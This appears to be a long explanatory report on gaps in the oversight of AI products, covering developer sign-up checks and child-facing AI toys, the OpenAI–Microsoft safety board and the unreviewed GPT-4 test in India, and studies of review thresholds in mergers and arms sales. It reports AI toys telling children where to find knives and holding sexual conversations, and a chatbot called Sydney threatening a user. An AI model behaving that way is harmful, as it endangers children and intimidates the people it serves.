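| Meta | No substantive ones | Not reported | Not reported |

Only Anthropic asked the obvious questions, but PIRG was still able to build its bear on Anthropic's platform. The coverage doesn't report the researchers' answers, so it is unclear whether they said the product was for children and Anthropic let it through, or whether their answers raised no concern. NBC also found that Anthropic required organisations to accept extra guidelines on products for minors but never showed those guidelines to developers who registered as individuals.

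PIRG also searched online for AI toys and found more than 20 advertised as using OpenAI's models and five advertised as using Google's. The five would break Google's terms if the advertising were true. But some toy makers misspelled the names of OpenAI's products or claimed to use both companies' systems, so claims about which model a toy uses may be unreliable.

In the sign-up test, only one organisation went through each process, and different answers or a different country might have led to different questions. The researchers also stopped at a prototype bear, and a few messages between it and its makers would give a monitoring system very little to detect. The test therefore can't show whether a provider would have noticed the bear once a company had sold thousands.

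In its reply, OpenAI pointed to that later stage, saying that its rules apply to every developer and that it runs classifiers, programs that automatically flag suspect content, to help prevent harm to minors. According to NBC News Clone, most leading AI companies monitor requests to their models and reserve the right to ban violators. Google and xAI did not answer NBC's requests for comment.

### Asking first or watching afterwards

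Monitoring can catch uses that a sign-up form misses, because a developer can lie on the form, or start with a homework app and add a toy a year later. AI companies are also better placed to monitor use than Microsoft was with Unit 8200's files, since every conversation passes through their models, along with the developer's instructions. A company that sees an instruction to talk to a five-year-old like a teddy bear can tell that the product is a toy.

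Even so, Kumma is evidence against relying on monitoring alone. FoloToy sold the bear openly with GPT-4o as its default, and OpenAI suspended the company only when PIRG published its report. OpenAI may already have been investigating, but the timing suggests it acted because of the report. Long conversations are a particular weakness. OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its models' safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions", and a child may talk to a favourite toy for hours.

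A ban also works only if the provider can recognise the customer it has banned. If the provider asks for little more than an email address and a card number, a suspended developer can come back with new ones. Better checks at sign-up would make monitoring more effective, even if they turned few people away.

Asking more questions won't achieve much by itself, as PIRG's bear on Anthropic's platform suggests. When a developer says a product is for children, the provider has to act on that answer, for example by testing the product or monitoring the account more closely. R.J. Cross, who led PIRG's research, told Landymore that an AI company should at least want a list of everyone who had said they were making a product for children. Keeping such a list would be much less work than screening every developer. It would miss developers who lied, but a provider that caught one would have a clear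 reason to close the account.

A stricter process would also have drawbacks. Self-service access lets students and small companies try a model in an afternoon, and most of them will never build anything dangerous. Developers who find one provider too slow can switch to another. Kumma's owners could change models from a menu, and the alternative available in 2025 gave the worst answer about matches.

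The toys are better evidence than the Microsoft and Google contracts that small deals escape review. Mattel, the maker of Barbie, announced a partnership with OpenAI in 2025, while how FoloToy obtained its access is not public. PIRG's test indicates, however, that a company like FoloToy needed only to fill in a form. The low price is only part of the explanation, because the providers chose to sell without asking questions, and a customer with a much larger budget could presumably have signed up in the same way. A negotiated deal also doesn't settle whether the product is a good idea. In March, Senator Gillibrand's office (2026) released a letter about AI toys that had told users where to find knives, and about a plush bunny that had held sexually explicit conversations. The letter also included a question about why OpenAI had agreed to work with Mattel when OpenAI advises that ChatGPT is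 not meant for children under 13.

### Changes since the tests

FoloToy seems to have fixed its bear, Kumma. When PIRG tested seven toys for its 2026 report, Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations even in long chats, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). But two other toys gave sexually explicit answers and the locations of dangerous objects. One of them, a $120 stuffed panda from GoLabs, listed ten places to look for knives. The other, a plastic bunny that Alilo markets for children as young as three, had also failed PIRG's tests the year before, and Alilo had promised a rigorous review. In January, Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that rates media for families, judged 27% of the AI toy responses it tested inappropriate for children, although every toy had safeguards.

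It is unclear whether any AI company has added questions to its sign-up process since March 2026. Cross was still complaining in November that AI companies leave safety to "unvetted third parties".

Amazon has gone further. On 23 November more than 150 organisations and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling AI toys for children. They had counted more than 50 on Amazon's US site, many advertised for three-year-olds but with age settings of 16 to 18. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) reported that Amazon then removed toys from at least eight brands and said that sellers of AI toys would need its prior approval. The advocacy group Fairplay, which helped organise the letter, said a few toys remained on Amazon and that eBay had not taken similar action.

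Amazon has not explained how it will decide which toys to approve. It also removed Miko's products, even though PIRG's testers had noted improvements in the Miko 3. A retailer that removes a whole category does not have to tell good safeguards from bad ones, but it gives toy makers less reason to improve their safeguards.

In September 2026, California passed a four-year moratorium on making and selling certain chatbot toys for children under 16, starting on 1 January 2027. Amazon has said it will not sell the toys there once the ban begins, according to KQED's *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns*. New York's five-year moratorium covers toys for children aged 12 and younger and takes effect on 22 February. Both laws depend on the kind of toy and the child's age, so they don't exempt small toy companies. But as Giella described them, the laws restrict toy makers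 and sellers and don't require an AI company to ask a new developer what it plans to build.

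## OpenAI's safety board and the GPT-4 test in India

PIRG's researchers could build a talking bear on a leading company's model in minutes because nobody had to approve it. OpenAI and its largest investor, Microsoft, had a stricter process for OpenAI's most capable new models. A joint committee was supposed to review each one before release, regardless of how much revenue it might bring in. In 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India without that committee's approval.

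Former OpenAI employees and directors testified about the test in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They also testified about the launch of ChatGPT and a dispute over a model called GPT-4 Turbo. News reports have sometimes conflated the three events, although different people were left uninformed each time.

### What the safety board did

Microsoft (2023) described the committee, called the Deployment Safety Board, in a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit. The two companies set up its processes in 2021, before any law required them. They agreed on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needed a closer look. A model that reached one went through roughly these steps:

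1. Staff tested the model, partly by trying to make it misbehave. Sometimes outsiders tested it too.
2. They wrote up the risks they had found, how they had measured them and what they had done about them.
3. The safety board reviewed this material before the model's first release or "downstream deployment", which means putting it into a product.
4. Microsoft then carried out a separate safety review of its own product.

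The thresholds triggered review based on what a model could do, so a free test needed review as much as a paid product did. The board's membership does not appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell how many seats each company had or who made the decision when the two disagreed.

The safety board was separate from OpenAI's board of directors, which oversaw the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI and could dismiss Altman, as it briefly did in November 2023. Piedmont Exedra reported that David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers hired as an expert witness, told the jury that a nonprofit's directors oversee its officers but do not manage it themselves. The directors would not have checked each model, but they needed to know whether the safety board was doing so.

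| Event | Date | Main complaint |
|---|---|---|
| India test | 2022 | Microsoft used GPT-4 without the safety board's approval, and Altman did not tell the directors |
| ChatGPT launch | 30 November 2022 | OpenAI did not tell its outside directors beforehand |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2023 | Altman allegedly misreported legal advice on whether the safety board had to see the model |

### The test in India

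*OpenAI #16*, a blog post by thezvi, quotes Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's April 2026 New Yorker investigation of Altman's record. In their account, an employee asked Tasha McCauley, a director, as she was leaving a board meeting if she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning that Microsoft had released the model there without a required safety review. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, said the matter was "kind of completely ignored".

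Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw at first told the New York Times that the Indian tests had not involved GPT-4, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. The company later confirmed that they had. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, also testified that Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in India before the safety board evaluated it, as Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026) reported. The main facts are therefore fairly well established.

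It is less clear what OpenAI's leaders knew beforehand. Madhyamam wrote that OpenAI had advised against the test, but also that nobody told its leadership at the time. The warning may have been about a different product. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* described a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about adding a GPT-4 chatbot to Bing, which Microsoft launched publicly in February 2023. It is also unclear when Altman learned of the Indian test. If he knew before the meeting, he left out something the directors would obviously have wanted to hear, but whoever should have told him is more at fault if he found out later.

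A message on Microsoft's support forum may show what some Indian users saw. On 23 November 2022, a user named Deepa Gupta complained that a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney had become rude and had answered a threat to report it with "You cannot report me to anyone. No one will listen to you". Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, could not confirm that the replies were genuine, but noted that they resembled what the new Bing told American users three months later. Ben Schmidt, a data specialist who had drawn attention to the post, said the Microsoft representative who answered it had "no idea what's going on".

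Thezvi treats Sydney and the GPT-4 test as the same thing. Microsoft told the Verge that it had begun testing Sydney, a chat feature "based on earlier models", in India in late 2020. Gupta may therefore have been talking to an older model, or Microsoft may have put GPT-4 into the existing feature. Either way, a customer had reported disturbing behaviour more than two months before the new Bing appeared, and the support desk does not seem to have passed the report to anyone who understood it. GitHub's support staff had no rule requiring them to escalate what they knew about ICE either.

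On another occasion, the directors may have received a misleading account of the safety board's work. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises part of a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, says that in winter 2022 Altman told the directors the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, another director, later learned that it had approved only one. Both this and the Indian test point to the same weakness, which is that the directors depended on Altman to tell them what the safety board had decided.

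### How the directors heard about ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free research preview a week after Gupta's complaint. Toner objected to the launch, saying the directors had found out about it from Twitter. Her objection did not concern the safety board.

Toner first said this publicly in May 2024 (Fortune, 2024) and repeated it in a video deposition for the trial. She said she was "used to" the board not being informed, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Altman and two other OpenAI executives were also directors, so her complaint can only have applied to the outside directors.

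Shivon Zilis, also a director at the time, supported Toner's account. She testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis is hardly a neutral witness, since she works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, but Toner has no such tie to Musk.

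OpenAI has a reasonable defence. ChatGPT ran on a model from the GPT-3.5 series, which was weaker than GPT-4, and few people expected a free preview to become one of the most popular products in the world. Technology companies don't usually tell their directors about every preview. But OpenAI's directors had an unusual job, because the nonprofit existed to make sure that AI benefited humanity. The company should at least have emailed them about releasing a chatbot to the public.

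### The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo

OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper successor to GPT-4, in November 2023. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers did not think the model needed to go to the safety board. Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026) reported that she checked with Jason Kwon, a senior lawyer at the company, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing". She then made sure the safety board reviewed the model, according to AI Directory.

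Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended instead that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, and asked Schizer how a board should view that. Schizer answered that directors could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Molo had asked him to assume those facts, so Schizer's answer is not evidence that OpenAI skipped the review, and Murati's testimony suggests that the company did not skip it.

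Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that Altman disagreed on the stand with testimony that depicted him as dishonest. An innocent explanation is possible, since two people can come away from the same lawyer with different answers. Murati now runs a rival company, which gives her some reason to be critical. But in 2023 she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive and had pressed the directors to justify firing him, so she was not simply a longtime opponent.

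Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and director, described the dispute in a 2023 memo to the independent directors, but the memo largely repeats Murati's account and can't confirm it. In a deposition two years later, Sutskever said that the screenshots on this point had come from Murati and that he had not spoken to Kwon. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board.

Some coverage has merged this dispute with the Indian test. Sarkari Forms' *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, a copy of a Business Insider article, says McCauley testified that Altman had misreported the legal advice on reviewing GPT-4 Turbo "before its launch in India". The Indian test took place in 2022, about a year before OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo. Either McCauley or the reporter may have confused the two.

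### A verdict on timing

On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the jury took about two hours to reject Musk's claims. It found that he had sued too late and did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose (Fortune, 2026). The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict the same day (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026).

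The jurors also did not need to decide whether Microsoft had helped OpenAI break its obligations, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Therefore, no court has ruled on whether Altman misled the directors about India, ChatGPT or GPT-4 Turbo.

When OpenAI announced Altman's firing in November 2023, it said he "was not consistently candid in his communications" with the board, according to an index of trial exhibits on Hugging Face, but it did not name any incident. Toner testified that the directors had acted on "a pattern of behavior" rather than any single cause.

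### A harmless model and a bad precedent

Campbell told the court that the model Microsoft tested in India was not especially dangerous and that the precedent was what mattered, according to TokenFeed, a digest of trial coverage. This is a fair way to judge the case, because the early GPT-4 was not very capable by later standards, and the worst that anyone has linked to the Indian tests is some rude, frightening replies.

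Some faults probably appear only when many people use a product. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, said of the new Bing's strange conversations in 2023 that they "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Microsoft could defend a small live test on those grounds, but the safety board could have considered them too and approved a limited test. Microsoft didn't give it the chance, and people who skip a review because they expect a model to be harmless are relying on the judgement that the review is meant to check.

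The safety board's review was not very rigorous. According to Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for the Verge, Toner said in her deposition that making AI models was "more like alchemy than chemistry", and that the board's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time. The board might well have approved the Indian test and missed Sydney's hostile replies.

A review based on revenue would not have caught the test either. Bing users paid nothing, and ChatGPT was free at launch. Developers paid for GPT-4 Turbo, but a new model has earned nothing when someone must decide whether to review it. Under approval limits like those NeuGroup's member described, a free test would fall in the lowest band.

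Microsoft more likely bypassed the safety board because it was in a commercial hurry than because the test lacked revenue, although nobody has published its reasons. The board had no money threshold below which tests were exempt, and the business behind this test was large. Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI the following year and was preparing to use its technology to challenge Google in search.

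GPT-4 Turbo apparently went through review when the Indian test did not, and the safety board's rules do not explain why. If Murati's account is right, the difference was that she doubted what she had heard and asked the lawyer. In India, Microsoft already had a model it could run, and the safety board evidently had no practical way to stop it. A good trigger for review does little if a company can release a model before the reviewers have answered.

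### OpenAI's present committees

OpenAI has since built a more formal system, the Preparedness Framework, which it published in December 2023. The framework ties safety measures to a model's capabilities and gave the directors a veto over risky releases. OpenAI also promised regular drills to test its safety work "against the pressures of our business and our own culture", Lokmat Times reported. Those pressures appeared in 2024. Sun Journal reported that testers squeezed the safety evaluations for GPT-4o, the first major model under the framework, into a single week despite complaints from employees.

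Two bodies now have the main roles. The Safety Advisory Group is made up of OpenAI staff. Under the version of the framework that OpenAI published in April 2025, the group reviews releases that might plausibly cross a capability threshold and that existing safeguards do not cover. These include:

- new frontier models for use outside the company
- AI agents that are much more capable than earlier ones, even if only OpenAI uses them
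- major changes to how people can use an existing model, such as letting them download it

The group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or someone he appoints decides.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is made up of directors. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, has chaired it since 2024. OpenAI's leaders brief the committee on safety evaluations for major model releases, and it can delay a release until they deal with its concerns. It belongs to the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which owns 26% of the for-profit company. But all but one of the foundation's directors also sit on the for-profit's board, as thezvi pointed out, so they have duties to both organizations.

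Neither the joint safety board nor the directors' committee has a revenue threshold for review. An early GPT-4 would clearly have counted as a new frontier model under these rules, but the rules govern OpenAI's releases, and Microsoft ran the test in India. It is unclear whether the joint safety board still operates. The directors' committee is entitled to a briefing before a major release, which McCauley was not, but it still hears mostly what the executives choose to include.

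## What happens when small deals are exempted from review: evidence from mergers, arms sales and procurement

The company cases can't show what a size threshold does by itself. GitHub and Siemens probably had approval limits that kept small sales away from senior people, but there is no way to know whether someone would have stopped those sales if the limits had been lower. A reseller, a secretive customer or a determined executive could also explain why a deal went ahead.

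Governments also exempt small transactions from review, and they sometimes change what counts as small. Researchers can then compare what happened to similar deals before and after the change.

### The merger threshold that rose in 2001

Before the late 1970s, American companies that bought a competitor often did so quietly. By the time the antitrust authorities found out, the two businesses were usually too entangled to separate. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 ended most of these "midnight mergers". It requires companies to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department before merging and then wait, typically for up to 30 days, while officials decide whether to investigate.

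Small mergers were exempt from notification from the start, because legislators thought only large ones could do much harm to competition. The original exemption covered deals below roughly $10 million to $15 million, depending on the measure. An amendment raised the threshold to $50 million in February 2001. Companies planning a $30 million merger no longer had to tell officials about it, but the rules on which mergers were legal did not change, and officials could still sue to stop it.

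In *Stealth Consolidation* (2019), the economist Thomas Wollmann studied how much the notices had mattered by comparing mergers that needed one only before 2001 with larger mergers that needed one throughout. A recession or a new president would probably have affected both groups, so a change among the newly exempt mergers alone most likely came from the higher threshold.

The yearly averages below come from Wollmann's *Online Appendix to "Stealth Consolidation"* (2018). They cover 1994 to 2000 and 2002 to 2011.

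| Yearly average | Newly exempt, before | Newly exempt, after | Still reportable, before | Still reportable, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mergers | 2,128 | 1,595 | 1,536 | 1,271 |
| Notices | 1,732 | 5 | 1,240 | 950 |
| Investigations | 160 | 12 | 286 | 250 |
| Investigations per 100 mergers | 7.5 | 0.8 | 18.6 | 19.7 |

The authorities investigated the larger mergers about as often as before, but investigated the newly exempt ones only a tenth as often. The figures of 160 and 12 are partly estimates, because Wollmann had no FTC figure for investigations of unreported mergers and so doubled the Justice Department's. Investigations that began with a notice fell from 135 a year to almost none.

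The total number of newly exempt mergers went down after 2001, as did the number of larger ones, so a simple count would not reveal whether companies had reacted to the new threshold. Wollmann therefore also separated mergers between companies in the same industry, which might be rivals, from all others. The estimate works like this:

effect = (change in rival mergers − change in other mergers, if newly exempt) − (the same difference, if still reportable)

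The result was about 324 extra mergers between rivals a year, equal to a fifth of all newly exempt mergers in the later period. Excluding either the software industry or mergers worth more than $150 million lowers the estimate to about 240. Wollmann attributed practically all of the rise to companies responding to the weaker scrutiny, which means the notices had mostly worked by discouraging companies from attempting such mergers.

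Wollmann put the yearly revenue of the companies bought in these extra mergers at $53 billion over ten years. That figure follows from 324 mergers a year and average revenue of $16.36 million for each company. (The appendix prints a lower average, $15.42 million, beside the calculation, which would give $50 billion.)

### Were the extra mergers harmful?

The study shows that companies merged more when they did not have to report their mergers, but it does not show that customers were harmed. Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals "Stealth" Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, accepted that mergers had increased but objected to the conclusions people drew from it.

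One problem is that Wollmann counted two companies as rivals if they shared a four-digit industry code, so a funeral home in Boston would count as competing with one in Seattle. In 52 of the 80 criminal cartel cases in an analysis Stapp cited, the industry was at least 100 times the apparent size of the affected market. Some of the mergers may also have made companies more efficient. The government blocked so few mergers of any size, about 13 a year before the change and 9 after, that the data can't show whether it stopped fewer harmful ones.

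Stapp also suggested that companies might have bought smaller targets to save on regulatory costs. That would explain a general rise in small mergers, but it less easily explains a rise concentrated among companies in the same industry. Stapp's suggestion that companies wanted to avoid being wrongly accused of harming competition fits the pattern better. Wollmann had himself written that the findings "do not on their own advocate for one policy over another".

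### Dialysis clinics

Wollmann next studied a single industry, dialysis, where harm is easier to measure. Dialysis clinics clean the blood of people whose kidneys have failed. Patients typically go three times a week for four hours at a time, so they need a clinic close to home. Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, sets most of the prices, so clinics compete mainly on quality of care.

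A clinic is worth only about $4 million, so for most of the period that *How to Get Away with Merger* (Wollmann 2020) examines, a company could buy a dozen of a rival's clinics without notifying anyone. But if a town has two clinics and the owner of one buys the other, even a low-priced deal leaves patients there with no alternative.

The data cover more than 4,300 clinic acquisitions between 1996 and 2017, about half of them exempt from notification. For each, Wollmann calculated how much it would increase a standard index of market concentration:

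increase = 2 × buyer's market share × target's market share

If two clinics split a town's market equally, merging them raises the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration by 5,000 points (2 × 50 × 50, using their percentage shares). If the town has ten equal clinics, merging two of them raises it by only 200.

When the FTC received notice of an acquisition, it almost never intervened if the deal barely changed the concentration index. It made the companies give up clinics in nearly 75% of deals that raised the index by about 2,000 points, and in almost all deals that would have left one or two competitors. When an acquisition was exempt from notice, the FTC hardly ever intervened, even if the result was a local monopoly. Lack of interest in small deals does not seem to be the reason, because among the acquisitions officials knew about, they acted on small ones as often as large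 ones.

According to Wollmann's summary of *How to Get Away with Merger*, after exempt acquisitions that greatly increased concentration, patients' yearly survival rate fell from 86% to 84%, and the share of patients hospitalized rose from 64% to 68%. The average clinic treated 39 patients, so this means nearly one additional death a year at each clinic. Reported acquisitions had no such effect, presumably because the FTC had blocked the dangerous ones. Patients' health had been stable before the exempt acquisitions, which makes it less likely that the buyers had picked clinics already in decline.

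Wollmann then used a model of the industry to estimate the effect of requiring companies to report every dialysis merger. The estimated benefits were about $2.1 billion, mostly from longer lives, and the extra cost to the government was $10 million. This leaves out the companies' filing costs. But there were somewhat more than 2,000 exempt acquisitions, so filing would have had to cost around $1 million per clinic, a quarter of what a clinic was worth, to cancel the benefits.

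The dialysis study addresses most of Stapp's objections, at least for this industry. It examines local markets, measures deaths and hospital stays, and includes hundreds of blocked acquisitions. It is good evidence that exempting small transactions can cause serious harm when a transaction's price has little to do with how many people depend on it.

### Deals priced to stay small

A threshold also gives people a reason to make a deal look smaller. US law forbids companies from arranging a merger to avoid notification, with fines that can exceed $42,000 a day. Wollmann assumed companies mostly obeyed, but this was hard to check from prices alone because companies often choose round numbers. In the appendix data, 293 mergers were priced at exactly $50 million, compared with ten or fewer in each of the $100,000 bands on either side.

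In *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, John Kepler, Vic Naiker and Christopher Stewart reported signs of manipulation in mergers from 2001 to 2019. An unusual number of deals fell just below the review threshold, and the cluster moved each year as the threshold rose. They found no cluster among hotel and real estate deals, which are always exempt, so the parties have no reason to stay below the threshold.

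The contracts suggest how companies kept deals below the review threshold. The buyer might offer a lower price and make up for it with a job for the seller's chief executive or better insurance for the seller's directors. Many of the contracts also included an earnout, a payment that depends on how the business performs after the sale, which gives the buyer some freedom in setting the deal's official value. An earnout can keep a merger's stated value down, much as a small first order did for Capgemini's contract with ICE. The deals clustered just below the threshold were more often between competitors, and in retail, rivals' prices rose afterwards.

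Exempting small deals may do harm even when companies don't manipulate deal values to avoid review. In *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes*, Aggarwal and Baxamusa studied purchases of publicly listed companies, whose value is difficult to disguise, and found no clustering of deals below the notification threshold. Yet the combined companies spent less on research and produced fewer patents after exempt mergers than after mergers just above the threshold. The declines were greater when the buyer had not yet been through a notified merger. Aggarwal and Baxamusa attribute this to regulators watching companies they have already dealt with more closely, including their later small purchases.

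An exemption can also make deals harder to see for people other than the reviewers. In Wollmann's *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*, about 60% of the mergers between 1994 and 2011 had no published price. After the reporting threshold rose, the number of these mergers grew by nearly 50% relative to those with published prices. Lawyers had been warning clients that announcing a merger could attract the authorities' attention. When a company raises its approval limits, people outside the sales team may likewise stop learning about smaller deals, if the request for approval was the only document that described those deals to them.

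### Arms sales below the line

The US State Department must notify Congress before it approves large arms transfers. For countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, the rule applies above $14 million for major defence equipment and $50 million for other equipment. Members of Congress had put holds on several large sales to the two countries, mainly because airstrikes by the Saudi-led coalition in Yemen were killing civilians.

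The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Department of State's Role in Arms Transfers* (2020) counted 4,221 approvals of arms transfers below the thresholds since January 2017. They were worth an estimated $11.2 billion, or about $2.7 million each on average. Their combined value exceeded that of the package of larger sales, worth about $8.1 billion, that the Secretary of State got past Congress in May 2019 through a controversial emergency declaration.

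Some of the small transfers contained components of precision-guided munitions, the same type of weapon that Congress was holding up in the larger sales. This was lawful because the statute does not require notice below the thresholds. The inspector general did not report that anyone had split orders to avoid Congress, and did not trace any components to a particular airstrike.

The Secretary of State knew at least the outline, because an under secretary reported in 2018 and 2019 that the department intended to approve more of these components despite the holds. The thresholds therefore kept the transfers from review by the outside body that objected to them, while the department's own leaders knew about them and went ahead.

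High-level attention did not guarantee a careful check either. The Secretary had personally approved the emergency package, but the inspector general found that the department had not fully assessed the risk its munitions posed to civilians. The department disputed that it had to do so.

The arms case also shows that a threshold applied to each transaction separately can miss a large total. Thousands of approvals for two customers added up to $11.2 billion, and none of them required a notice. Merger rules are stricter because a company that buys another in stages has to add its earlier purchases to the new one. Approval limits could work either way, but a limit on each customer's yearly total would at least catch an account that grows through many small orders.

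### Czech public contracts

Officials, like companies, can game thresholds. A 2006 Czech procurement reform let public bodies choose in advance which companies could compete for contracts expected to be worth less than a set amount. For larger contracts, they had to hold a more open competition.

Palguta and Pertold (2017) found contracts bunched just below the threshold, especially for construction and services. If officials had estimated values honestly, there should have been about as many contracts slightly above the threshold as slightly below it. The manipulated contracts were three times as likely to go to companies with hidden owners. A desire to avoid paperwork would not explain why anonymous companies benefited so much.

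Palguta's related study, *Concealed Ownership of Contractors, Manipulation of Tenders*, used more than 15,300 tenders from 2005 to 2010. After the reform, manipulation increased much more among tenders won by contractors with anonymous owners. Hidden ownership makes corruption easier to conceal but doesn't prove it. The studies suggest that contracts just below a threshold may be riskier than average, because the people with the most to hide have the strongest reason to keep contracts below it.

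### Distance from headquarters

Small size is only one reason a company's leaders may overlook something. Microsoft's trouble with its Israeli sales office raised the possibility that distant offices can get away with more. This is hard to test by counting visits from headquarters, because managers may most often visit the offices where they already suspect a problem.

Heese and Pérez Cavazos (2020), in *When the Boss Comes to Town*, avoided this problem by using new airline routes. Airlines seldom open a route because one company's factory is breaking safety rules, but a new route makes it easier for that company's managers to visit the factory. In a column for Strategic Finance, the researchers gave the example of a company based in Philadelphia with a facility in Portland, Oregon. A direct flight introduced in 2006 cut the journey by two hours. They could compare the Portland facility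 with the company's other facilities, and with Portland facilities whose headquarters were elsewhere.

Their data covered 1,165 companies and 21,268 violations of federal rules between 2000 and 2017. When the journey became at least two hours shorter, violations at a facility fell by only 2%, but penalties fell by 23.4%. The researchers concluded that managers had concentrated on preventing the expensive violations.

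Workplace safety and health made up 73.5% of the violations but only 12% of the penalties, while environmental violations were about a tenth of the total but accounted for 59.2% of the penalties. If managers use fines to decide what to look for, they may neglect harms that cost the company little, which is the same weakness as judging a contract by its revenue.

Visits helped mostly at companies with weak internal controls, so good controls may partly replace them. Broadband reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it. At companies under strong pressure to perform, visits led to more misconduct, perhaps because local managers cut corners to impress the visitors. Microsoft's Israeli office was among the fastest-growing in its group, so more visits from executives who wanted to hear about growth might not have helped.

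The study measures how long visits would take, not the visits themselves, and it mostly covers factories, mines and similar sites in the United States. Selling cloud storage to a foreign army is a very different business. But the study is one of the few pieces of evidence here that comes from inside companies.

### What applies to AI companies

Governments set most of these thresholds for outsiders, whereas a company's approval limits bind its own staff. An AI company should therefore be able to spot exempted deals more easily than the FTC can. The FTC may never hear of a merger that nobody reports, but a company can search its own contracts, bills and support messages, whatever a deal is worth. GitHub's sales staff, for example, celebrated the ICE renewal in an internal chat channel. Exempting small deals from approval should do less damage inside a company, as long as somebody checks those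 records.

The dialysis results also depended on a reviewer who was willing to block deals. The FTC had a clear legal test and an index that roughly measured the danger, and it did not profit from the merger. Reviewers at an AI company have no comparable index for the harm a customer might do, and their employer earns money from the sale. Google's leaders knew about Maven and approved it anyway, so sending more small deals to company leaders might change very little.

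The cost of review also differs. The dialysis study covered about 200 clinic acquisitions a year, few enough for officials to examine individually. An AI company that sells self-service access probably opens far more developer accounts than that every day. Wollmann's low cost estimate is relevant to negotiated contracts with governments or large companies, but it is of little use for estimating the cost of questioning every developer.

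Deterrence seems more likely to carry over to AI companies. If salespeople know that a certain type of customer will trigger a closer check, some may not pursue that customer, or may ask the awkward questions earlier. Manipulation of deal sizes probably carries over too. A salesperson who can approve deals of up to $250,000 and wants to close one this week could split an order in two, or start with a small order and expand it later. The Czech officials are the nearest comparison, because they estimated the value of their own organisations' purchases.

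All of this is inference, because no published study appears to test approval limits directly. Such a test would be fairly simple. If a company raised its limit for sales staff from $250,000 to $1 million, a researcher could compare the deals between those two amounts, which lost senior review, with larger deals that kept it, before and after the change. Complaints, usage policy breaches and cancelled contracts could serve as rough measures of harm. The researcher would need the company's sales records and old approval tables, which companies rarely share, but any large AI company that has changed its limits could run the comparison itself.

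## What company law requires directors to watch

An approval table settles who may sign a contract, but in the United States, what a company's directors have to know is mostly a question of Delaware law. Roughly two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are incorporated in Delaware, according to Meson, a corporate lawyer who wrote about AI and directors' duties in June 2026. Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware companies. Microsoft is incorporated in Washington State, and Siemens and Capgemini fall under German and French law respectively.

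### The duty to have a reporting system

Delaware law once required directors to do little monitoring. In *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers* (1963), shareholders sued the directors of an equipment maker whose employees had fixed prices with competitors. The company had more than 31,000 employees and delegated decisions to the lowest level of management that could handle them. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the directors were not liable, because they had no duty to set up "a corporate system of espionage" to find wrongdoing unless they had cause for suspicion.

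A decentralised company therefore had a good excuse, which was that nobody had told the board. *In re Caremark* (1996) took most of it away. Caremark, a healthcare company, had paid about $250 million after federal investigations into its payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Shareholders sued the directors and then settled. Chancellor William Allen, who approved the settlement, wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure information about serious problems reaches them. Directors can breach this duty in two ways:

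1. They make no real attempt to set up a reporting system.
2. They have a system but consciously ignore the warnings, or "red flags", that it produces.

Allen also called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win. Jones Day still found that description accurate 23 years later in *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019). Shareholders have to show bad faith, which according to Goodwin's *The Caremark Chimera* (2019) means that the directors ignored red flags or "were conscious of the fact that they were not doing their jobs". Showing that the reporting system was clumsy or that the board carelessly overlooked a warning is not enough.

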